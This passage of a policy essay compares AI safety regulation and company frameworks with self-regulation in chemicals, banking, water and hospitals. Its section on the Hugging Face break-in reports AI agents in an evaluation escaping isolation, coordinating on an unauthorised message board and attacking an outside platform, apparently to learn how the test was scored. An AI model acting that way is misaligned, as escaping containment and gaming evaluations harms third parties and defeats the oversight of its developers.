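In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) would regulate uses and their effects instead. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and check computer code, and each use raises different concerns. The features these uses share are technical, such as the amount of computing, and Wang and colleagues consider them a poor guide to most harms. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in reply to this kind of proposal, that rules on uses impose a cost on everyone who adopts AI and so discourage adoption.

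The two papers are mostly about different dangers. A law on hiring can protect applicants whichever model the employer uses, and employment experts can enforce it. But it does nothing about stolen weights or a model that escapes during testing, because both can happen before anyone uses the model for a regulated purpose. The EU's combination of the two approaches is therefore reasonable in principle, even if both of its lists have gaps.

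### Random checks and supervision of the whole sector

Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the CQC could keep visiting every trust in turn or choose trusts at random, so that every hospital knows it might be next. *Wisdom of patients*, another study of the CQC's data, notes that the regulator has a legal duty to use a risk-based approach, which is an obstacle to both options. Surprise visits would also give hospitals less chance to prepare. An informant quoted in *Accounting for failure*, a study of health regulation in England, recalled hospitals preparing for announced visits by "sending people who are a bit smelly on leave for the day".

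Random visits also show whether the scores work. If the CQC had inspected only its high-risk trusts, it would have found that 78 percent were performing poorly and might have concluded that the tool worked. It could only learn that the low-risk trusts were just as bad by visiting them. A regulator could keep most of its inspections for sites with high scores and still set aside one in ten for sites it believes are safe.

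For AI, a public institute could test a random sample of models below the cut-off. Open-weight models would be the easiest to start with because testers don't need the developer's permission. The sample would provide good evidence about common faults but little about rare ones. If four models out of 200 were dangerous and the institute tested ten a year, it would have about a 19 percent chance of testing at least one of them in a given year. In hospitals, by contrast, inspectors rated about 80 percent of trusts poorly, so almost any sample would have found problems.

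Neither company-based rules nor random checks would catch the supermarket agents, because both examine one company or model at a time. Catching them requires an authority that can see the whole sector, like the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which Parliament created after the crisis to watch for risks across the financial system. An AI equivalent would map which services depend on the same few models, test how different developers' agents work together, and compare incident reports from all of them. METR and AISI have begun to assess several companies' systems, but comparing companies does not show how their products affect one another.

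The authority would also need to receive the reports. California, New York and the European Union each collect their own, and Britain's experience with three financial authorities suggests that a danger can easily be missed when oversight is divided. If agents from a Californian developer and a French one together caused a shortage, each company might report its own agent's part to a different office, or decide that its agent had worked as intended and report nothing.

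## Companies writing and enforcing their own rules

Under California's AI law, companies write their own rules, apply them, and are usually the first to know when they have broken them. The state receives an incident report only if someone at the company decides to write one. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, Braithwaite (1982) proposed this kind of arrangement and answered nine objections to it. Researchers have since measured what happened in industries that tried parts of it.

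### Braithwaite's case and his doubts

Braithwaite thought companies were better at finding their own violations than governments were. The American parent company of an Australian drug factory he visited sent about three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. A quality manager elsewhere in the industry slipped understrength samples into the laboratory's work to see whether the staff would report them. A government inspector has no legal power to do this.

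But a company that can find its own violations may not want to stop them. Braithwaite expected that a company left to itself would correct the faults that cost it money and ignore many of the others. He therefore wanted the state to approve the rules, punish breaches and protect the internal inspectors.

Braithwaite admitted that he had no satisfactory answer to one objection, that companies would write their rules to evade the spirit of the law. Their lawyers would spend more time on each clause than any official could, and the agency would approve some provisions without seeing what they implied. Suppose the chemical agency approves a plant's rule that it will "promptly repair any significant leak". If a tank then drips solvent for a month, the plant's lawyer can argue that the leak was not significant, and the agency has already accepted that wording. His only reply was that companies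 also exploit loopholes in ordinary rules, and that simple rules written for one firm might have fewer of them.

Braithwaite also worried that officials would become too friendly with the companies whose rules they approved. National campaigners will fight a lax national standard, but few will read one factory's permit, though local people sometimes will. American miners, for example, had forced the federal mine safety agency to withdraw its approval of some companies' plans for supporting mine roofs. For coal dust, however, he wanted a national limit that no company could negotiate.

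Readers of Braithwaite's drafts worried most about the independence of internal inspectors. Managers can punish inspectors without dismissing them, by cutting their travel or giving them worse offices. In drug companies, the pressure often came from marketing managers, who wanted quality control to pass an almost acceptable batch during a shortage. Some American firms let only the president overrule quality control, and only in writing. Braithwaite thought few presidents would take that risk for one batch. His main safeguard was to make it a crime for a compliance director not to report an uncorrected violation to the government. He conceded that no arrangement could remove every threat to the inspectors' independence.

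### Paper compliance in the chemical industry

Paper compliance occurs when a company's documents satisfy a rule but its conduct stays the same. For example, if a rule requires only a safety director, a written policy on leaks and staff training in that policy, a plant can meet all three requirements and still leave a tank leaking.

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had vague rules and little enforcement. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, after public trust had fallen because of several disasters, above all the one at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Members adopted six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes did not limit how much a firm could pollute. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without stating an amount, so a firm could comply by using less office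 paper. Members graded their own progress every year with no outside check required, and the association expelled no one for falling short through the 1990s.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) is the best-known test of the programme. King and Lenox used the federal register of toxic releases to follow 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Chemicals in the register range from phosgene, once used as a weapon, to the much less toxic methanol, so they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and compared each plant's releases with that estimate.

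Firms with dirtier plants than their competitors were more likely to be members. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. Their study is therefore good evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement, but only weak evidence that the programme slowed it. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years, so a typical member could truthfully advertise its progress since joining.

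A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, while pollution across all the plants was falling by 4 percent a year. Firms that join a programme may differ from others in ways that also affect their pollution, so the study used statistical instruments, which are factors that influence membership but should not otherwise influence emissions. The estimate depends on how well the instruments meet those conditions, but it is consistent with King and Lenox's finding that the programme did not reduce its members' pollution.

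Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents than on pollution. Estimates for the same period range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. Braithwaite's argument about voluntary programmes would explain the contrast, because an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and injures its own employees, whereas the neighbours breathe much of the pollution.

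AI companies' promises may be uneven for the same reason. A developer whose model weights are stolen loses some of its most valuable property, so it would want good security even without a framework. It suffers much less of the harm if a stranger uses its model to make a weapon.

### Investment banks and sewage works

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offered to let large investment banks use internal models to calculate the capital of their brokerage businesses if they accepted SEC supervision of the whole group. The five big independent firms all accepted: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. They had a further reason to accept, because European rules would otherwise have exposed them to group supervision in Europe.

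Bear Stearns ran out of cash in March 2008, and JPMorgan bought it with help from the Federal Reserve. The SEC's inspector general reported that September that the bank had been meeting the capital and liquidity requirements of the SEC's voluntary supervision programme when it collapsed. SEC staff had noticed the bank's high leverage and its concentration in mortgage securities, but had not made it reduce either. By then Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and the other two banks in the programme had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme and said that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the banks' freedom to leave had weakened his staff's authority over them.

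Cox had a motive to blame the programme's design, since his own staff had seen the warning signs. Northern Rock also failed, even though its supervision was compulsory. Bear Stearns met the requirements and failed anyway, so the case is better evidence about the limits of compliance than about voluntary membership.

Around 2010 the Environment Agency made English water companies responsible for sampling their own treated sewage. In 2019 Ofwat, the industry's economic regulator, found that staff at Southern Water had manipulated the sampling. When they expected a sewage works to fail, they had tankers take the sewage away before the sampler came. Nothing then flowed from the outlet, so the sampler had nothing to test and recorded no failure. Southern Water agreed to pay £126 million, mostly as rebates to customers. In 2021 a court fined it a further £90 million for almost 7,000 illegal discharges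 of sewage between 2010 and 2015.

The staff deceived the regulator, which went beyond paper compliance. They did not have to falsify laboratory results, because they controlled when there was something to sample. An AI company has similar control if it decides which version of a model to test and when.

Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, led an independent review of the water sector that reported in July 2025. He proposed more automatic monitoring, public data, outside assurance and inspections, but did not recommend sending government samplers back to every works. The government promised to end self-monitoring in its existing form. Automatic instruments would have made Southern Water's trick much harder because they record continuously instead of on chosen days.

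### When self-regulation has worked

Some American states required plants to review their production processes and develop their own goals and procedures for reducing risk, a middle course between a voluntary code and an emissions limit. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, found that plants under these laws cut their toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a process so that it needed less solvent.

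The clearest difference from Responsible Care is that the state imposed the duty, so a dirty plant could not gain a good reputation by joining or escape it by leaving a trade association. The plans also dealt directly with the pollution that Bennear measured, while Responsible Care covered everything from emergency drills to customer relations. In both bodies of research, factories reported their own releases, so some of the measured change may come from how they filled in the forms.

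In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied which companies keep a promise to police themselves, using American industrial sites under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Sites were more likely to follow through if inspectors closely watched them and their competitors, and if the sites had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a bad record were less likely to follow through. They concluded that self-regulation could add to ordinary enforcement but could not replace it.

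King and Lenox compare Responsible Care with a success story, the American nuclear power industry. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, the scholar whose account they use, called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The industry also had few companies and little competition. AI has few leading companies too, but they compete fiercely, which gives each more reason to cut corners. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on outside pressure and on clear, impartial checks of compliance.

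### How company frameworks score

AI safety frameworks have much in common with the Responsible Care codes. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve AI frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, using only commitments that competitors have already published.

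Much of the problem was wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which most companies used even for steps as serious as a pause in development. It was also often unclear who made the final decision. "As appropriate" leaves an AI company the same discretion that "significant" left the plant with the leaking tank. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept.

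The frameworks were also weak on the independence that Braithwaite's readers worried about. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Braithwaite's reassurance about company presidents is also less convincing for AI companies. One batch of a drug matters little to a company president, but a frontier model may be most of what an AI company hopes to sell next year, so its chief executive has far more reason to overrule the person who objects.

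Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores involve judgement and that a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents. They also checked whether commitments were present but did not assess their quality. SaferAI chose a demanding benchmark, and industries such as aviation had decades to develop what it requires. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how safely a company behaves, though they are more useful for showing what outsiders can hold it to.

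Research on whether companies keep their promises has to rely on what they make public. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies that had made such commitments, using their public record. The companies averaged just over half the available marks, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The average for securing model weights was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. These low scores are weak evidence against the idea that developers protect weights out of self-interest, because a company has good reason to keep its security measures secret and this method gives no marks for secret measures.

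OpenAI also kept a promise in August 2026, when it slowed its Astra model because its framework required it. No study has yet compared the conduct of AI companies that adopted frameworks with that of similar companies that did not, as King and Lenox did for chemical companies. Such a study may not be possible because there are so few developers and no public register of their failures.

### What California can enforce

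SB 53 turned these documents into legal obligations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, describes the logic behind it. The state trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, and can also act against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

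Verification is much less developed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to check whether a company is following its framework, so the state would have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group advocates a stronger federal law, but the Carnegie report, which is much friendlier to SB 53, also finds that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

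The state can also punish a company only for breaking commitments the company itself wrote. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. A cautious lawyer will recommend that a developer promise "appropriate testing" before release rather than five named tests, because the vaguer promise is much harder to break. Braithwaite's approval stage was meant to deal with this problem, but SB 53 has no such stage.

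Officials' workload is a poor reason for leaving out approval. Braithwaite defended his scheme against the complaint that agencies would be overwhelmed by thousands of sets of company rules. He replied that officials took only a couple of working days to review most plans from mining companies, though an innovative plan could take thirty. Even if each of the dozen or so AI frameworks took an official half a year to review, a team of six could review them all in a year. Ziosi and colleagues list the required level of detail among the choices California still has to make, and a firm requirement would achieve some of what approval would.

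California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for the companies concerned. Braithwaite cites Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser's argument that a firm compares the cost of obeying a rule with the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in revenue would have to delay a release by a month, at a cost of $50 million, to finish a promised test. Even if it were certain to pay the maximum penalty for one violation, it would save $49 million by breaking its promise.

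The EU's maximum fine would change that calculation. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same developer, 3 percent is $300 million, so obeying would be cheaper if the chance of paying the full fine exceeded one in six. A real company would also consider its reputation, its customers and the risk of other lawsuits, which could cost more than either fine.

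Reputation can discipline companies only if the public knows which one failed. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that from January 2027 California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must publish one on what employees have reported. Both will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. The federal register that King and Lenox used identifies every plant, so they and anyone living nearby could tell which plants polluted more.

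### The Hugging Face break-in

The first serious test of these laws came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated for a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

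California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). Whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack is a separate question from whether it followed its own framework, because a company can keep every promise it has written and still be careless about something it never mentioned. A court that asks what a careful developer would have done applies a standard the company did not write, so vague wording in the company's framework is no defence.

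Lawsuits are a slow way to set standards, though, and they come after the damage. No court has yet ruled on the allegation. Federal officials have also turned to older, general law. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

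The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on December 4. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act does not cover such conduct because the Act exempts research, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026).

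Because the exemption ends when a model reaches the market, the argument is much weaker if an attack involved a model already on sale. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions". Hugging Face is a real-world setting, but OpenAI did not set out to run a test there, and the Act's definition of such testing seems meant for planned trials. The lawyers' reading is therefore plausible for an unreleased model, although the Act's preamble supports the opposite reading. If the lawyers' reading prevails, a developer could cause serious harm with an unreleased model and answer for it only under other laws. SB 53 avoids this problem because it also covers internal use.

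### Auditors, reviewers and whistleblowers

An outside auditor could discover broken promises before an accident reveals them, but much depends on who chooses the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports that these auditors tended to record emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

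AI companies usually choose their own reviewers. These reviewers can still be openly critical, as METR was in its October 2026 review of Anthropic. But even an unpaid reviewer needs the company to provide access to models and records, and the company can give that access to someone else next time. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that good reviewers are not enough to ensure a reliable review if the company controls the appointment.

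Audits can also fail because they check the wrong thing. From 2005 the chemical industry required every Responsible Care member to obtain third-party certification, a change that King and Lenox's findings had helped to justify. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared 1,136 facilities before and after the change and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. An earlier version, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, used a larger sample and found the same. Accidents are rare, so the studies might have missed a modest improvement. But certifiers mainly examine a company's management system, so they may confirm that the right procedures exist without establishing that the company follows them.

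The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, the industry's figures don't show whether Responsible Care caused the reduction.

On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The deadlines implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so they will choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled what the auditors should check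 against.

The promise still goes further than SB 53, which leaves outside evaluation optional. Its main defect is that each company will hire its own auditor, as companies did in Gujarat. The remedy tested there would be easy to copy with only six companies. They could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors and recheck part of their work.

Employees may know things that no auditor will find. SB 53 forbids retaliation against those who report catastrophic risks, and developers must tell staff about their rights and maintain an anonymous reporting channel. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains that a court can award only an injunction and lawyers' fees. A researcher who loses a well-paid job and many company shares might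 get an order to stop the retaliation, but no damages under this law.

Under Braithwaite's proposal, a compliance director would have faced prosecution for failing to report, and could tell an angry chief executive that the law left no choice. SB 53 protects employees who decide to speak, but does not require a company's head of safety to tell the state when management has overruled a safety decision. An amendment could create that duty without any new inspectors, although officials would still need to look at the company's records occasionally to check that the reports were complete.

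### From principles to rules

More specific rules would leave less room for evasion. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a rule that a developer must test for dangerous abilities by a set procedure. A rule tells the developer exactly what to do, and it is easier to enforce because enforcing a principle requires somebody to judge each case. But a rule is less flexible, goes out of date quickly and can encourage companies to tick boxes, which is another form of paper compliance.

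Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers start mostly with principles and probably move toward rules over time. Some requirements could be specific from the beginning, like SB 53's deadlines for reporting incidents. The recommendation assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. They accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably want more rules from the start.

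Schuett and colleagues don't expect developers' incentives to match the public interest, so they attach conditions to the freedom developers get early on. They say regulators and third parties must closely oversee how developers apply the principles, and governments must urgently build up their own expertise. California has adopted the flexible part of this plan without most of the oversight. Schuett and colleagues also assume that officials are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. If they are right, SB 53 does not give officials the job they are best suited to, which is reviewing each framework before it takes effect.

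## Keeping the rules up to date as risks change

An official who approves a company's rules can judge them only against the dangers known at the time. Suppose the chemical agency scores plants on twenty substances its advisers once recommended, and the plants gradually replace these with a cheap new solvent that isn't on the list. Every plant's score improves and the agency reports its best year, even though the solvent is killing fish in the river. Someone would have to question the list to find the cause, but nothing in the agency's own figures suggests a reason to do so.

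### Model myopia

Black and Baldwin call this problem model myopia: regulators become attached to a fixed set of risk indicators, which keeps them from noticing new risks. It can affect even competent officials. An inspector who follows the checklist and misses a danger can show the completed checklist afterwards, while one who spends two days on a hunch about an unlisted solvent and finds nothing has to explain the visits that didn't happen. Staff are therefore safest when they follow the framework, so they don't report what it omits, and the agency never gets the information it would need to correct it. Comparing scores from year to year doesn't help much, because it only tests the framework on the risks already in it, and officials can also game the scores.

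Before 2008, financial supervisors made a mistake of this kind about securitisation, in which a bank bundles loans together and sells the bundle to investors in pieces. They believed that this made the financial system safer by spreading losses across many institutions and countries. If a bank sells £1 billion of mortgages to 50 investors and a tenth of the money is lost, each investor loses £2 million, which a large fund can absorb. But if the bank also lent the investors the money to buy the mortgages, and promised to take them back if nobody else would, the losses return to the bank in a crisis, although its supervisor had recorded the sale as a reduction in risk.

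Such links concentrated the danger that supervisors thought the banks had dispersed. The belief was also hard to correct, because supervisors who were confident that the market was managing the risk had little reason to check. Black and Baldwin add that banks in Australia and Canada fared far better, although regulators there also had well-developed risk-based systems, so risk-based supervision evidently doesn't make such a mistake inevitable.

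### Overrating firms' managers

Some regulators found by back-testing that their staff had overrated firms' controls by about 30 percent. Black and Baldwin say that regulators who back-test return to an assessment after a year to check whether the expected risks have appeared and whether the firm's controls worked.

Most regulators lower a firm's risk score when they trust its managers, so overrating the managers makes the firm look less risky than it is. Suppose a chemical plant has an inherent risk of 60 points and its managers deserve a deduction of 20. A supervisor who overrates them by 30 percent deducts 26, so the plant scores 34 instead of 40. If frequent inspections begin at 35, the plant will not receive them.

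One regulator responded by changing the weight it gave to supervisors' assessments of management and controls. In the example, dividing every deduction by 1.3 would restore the correct score of 40. This correction is crude because it also penalises a firm whose managers deserved 26 points. It also corrects only an indicator that the regulator already uses, so it would not have added the new solvent to the list.

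### Blame and the swing to strictness

Managers at some agencies persuaded their staff to accept risk-based regulation by suggesting that anyone who followed its procedures would be immune from criticism. This defence works only if senior managers accept that some low-priority firms will fail. Otherwise, according to Black and Baldwin, staff protect themselves in other ways, such as concentrating on whatever could cause political trouble.

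In *A Theory of Risk Colonization* (2006), Henry Rothstein, Michael Huber and George Gaskell distinguish societal risks, which are dangers to the public, from institutional risks, which are dangers to the organisation managing those risks, such as blame and lawsuits. When a regulator explains openly how it handles societal risks, it also exposes the limits of what it can do, and this creates institutional risks. The regulator then starts to manage these too, and they can come to shape its work. For example, a crash that kills twenty people would ruin a rail regulator's reputation, so the regulator may neglect common minor accidents that together kill as many.

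Patients at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust in England's health service, suffered severe neglect between 2005 and 2009. The hospital's death rate was high, but its managers blamed errors in how staff had coded patients' conditions. Bereaved relatives were already campaigning about the care in February 2008, when the regulator Monitor granted the trust greater independence, a status that depended heavily on finances and governance. A public inquiry led by the barrister Robert Francis concluded in 2013 that the trust's board had pursued waiting-time targets, financial balance and the new status at the expense of patients. The inquiry also criticised the regulators for failing to put the warning signs together. The relatives had the most important information, but it did not fit the measures officials used.

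Officials responded by inspecting much more, beginning with the Care Quality Commission's visits to every hospital trust from 2013. The danger may be no greater after a disaster than before, but officials tolerate less of it. A financial regulator described the same effect to Black during the banking crisis, saying that "events drive you up the probability curve".

This is partly healthy, because public bodies should respond to the public. But it also ties staff up in investigating past accidents. When Black and Baldwin wrote, Britain's Health and Safety Executive was spending about 60 percent of its inspection resources on these investigations, not counting prosecutions. That left less time to look for dangers that had not yet hurt anyone.

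AI companies also react to events. OpenAI did not promise to revise its *Preparedness Framework* until after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's pause in November 2026 is a counterexample because no particular incident prompted it.

### Blind spots in AI frameworks

AI developers also prefer to examine what they can measure. Anthropic's July policy defines automated research as a danger in several fields, including energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, the company's evaluations cover only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. A better reason is that faster AI research could quickly bring on the dangers in all the other fields. But if a model became dangerously good at weapons design first, these particular evaluations would not test for that.

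Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation, but a danger the policy never mentions wouldn't count as a breach. Anthropic also asks employees to look for gaps in each Risk Report. In the August report, the company argues that its list of threats is sufficient, which at least gives outsiders a claim to dispute, whereas a bank supervisor in 2006 rarely had to defend the list of indicators.

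### Do revisions follow evidence or convenience?

AI companies revise their frameworks far more often than most public regulators revise their rules, so the frameworks are unlikely to become outdated through neglect. The greater danger is that a company changes a rule because it has become inconvenient. The table classifies the main changes by their effect, which sometimes differs from the company's description.

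| Version | Main change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Ended the commitment to pause and introduced Risk Reports | Loosened limits, tightened disclosure |
| Anthropic 3.1, early April 2026 | Settled what "doubling" the pace of AI progress means | Clarified, in the more lenient direction |
| Anthropic 3.2, late April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tightened |
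| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Direction unclear from the stated reason |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Narrowed the automated-research threshold and the guaranteed readership of unredacted reports | Loosened |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Required the company to disclose when it redacts a Risk Report | Tightened, though it already did so |
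| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion and allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor lacks them | Loosened |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Added a second framework that covers manipulation | Tightened |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Added a lower-profile set of tracked levels and a governance section | Tightened |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Merged machine-learning research with misalignment | Mostly clarified |

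The two changes to Anthropic's automated-research threshold show how much can depend on a definition. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic chose the first meaning. The first is normally harder to reach, because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress.

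In Anthropic's example, computing grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together have the effect of a ninefold increase in scale. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). The July revision dealt with a case in which AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. If a chip shortage would have cut the year's growth to threefold, and AI tools brought it back to ninefold, AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened without it. But the threshold isn't met, because overall progress is only normal. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture runaway acceleration, and in this case the trend might simply continue. The argument is reasonable, but the revision still means that fewer situations meet the threshold.

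In its 2026 revisions, Anthropic mostly loosened or narrowed the rules that could restrict its development of AI, but mostly tightened the rules on what it must disclose and who may review it. The main exception is who can read unredacted reports. All regular-clearance employees used to be entitled to them, but Anthropic now guarantees them to at least 200 people, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

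The timing of several changes looks convenient. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. On February 10, 2026, it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached its lower threshold for automated research. Version 3.0 removed that threshold two weeks later.

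Each change also had a plausible reason. Anthropic's teams thought the three-month deadline had led to rushed tests. The company considered a biological attack more likely to come from the many users who might get round its filters than from a few employees able to steal a model. Engineers tend to discover that a rule is badly written when they first apply it, so either honest learning or self-interest would lead to a revision at that point. Anthropic itself disclosed the missed deadline.

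Anthropic narrowed its automated-research threshold in July, later warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and declared on November 10 that it had, Zinner reports. This is the best evidence against the view that Anthropic changed the threshold merely for convenience, because a company rewriting definitions only to avoid meeting them would probably not have made that declaration. However, the declaration no longer required Anthropic to stop.

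OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added the same danger to its own, under the name harmful manipulation. Both companies could read much the same research, so evidence alone doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI's published criteria explain its choice, so the disagreement is easier to judge than Anthropic's removal of radiological and nuclear risks, which Anthropic did not explain.

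### A laboratory trial that finished too late

Even a company that wants to follow the evidence may get it too late. When quick tests of biological knowledge left the risk unclear, Anthropic supported a laboratory trial. Anthropic says the trial didn't settle the question, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

The results of an AI trial can be out of date by the time it ends. If the trial takes nine months and the developer releases a stronger model every three months, the results will be for a model three generations old. Drug trials don't have this problem because the drug doesn't change during the trial.

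A late result can still be useful if it shows that the old model substantially helped novices, because a stronger successor very probably does too and the company should keep its safeguards. If the old model didn't help, the result is only weak evidence about the successor. Slow trials can therefore seldom rule out a danger, which supports Anthropic's decision to apply strict safeguards before it had an answer.

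Researchers could make slow trials more useful by also giving the same model the quick tests. Doing this for several models might show them which quick-test scores correspond to real success in the laboratory, and they could then use those scores to assess the next model on the day it is ready. But this would stop working once models scored near the maximum on the quick tests.

### Europe's postponed duties

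Companies can rewrite their frameworks within weeks, whereas a European regulator usually has to wait for new legislation. Black and Baldwin warned that regulators without the power to make rules would find it hard to adapt, and gave the EU as an example. In the AI Act, lawmakers set dates in advance for the duties on high-risk systems, and the technical work fell behind.

Those duties are general, so the Act relies on technical standards to fill in the details. A company that follows the official standards is legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked two European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025.

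The EU responded by postponing the duties with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and dated July 8. It took effect on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
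| AI built into products that already have safety rules | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The postponement temporarily loosened the rules. The regulation's preamble, in a text from the Council of the EU, cites the delayed standards as a reason. That reason was genuine, since companies would otherwise have had to guess what compliance meant. But the postponement also suited the companies that had complained about the burden, and it leaves job applicants without these protections for another sixteen months.

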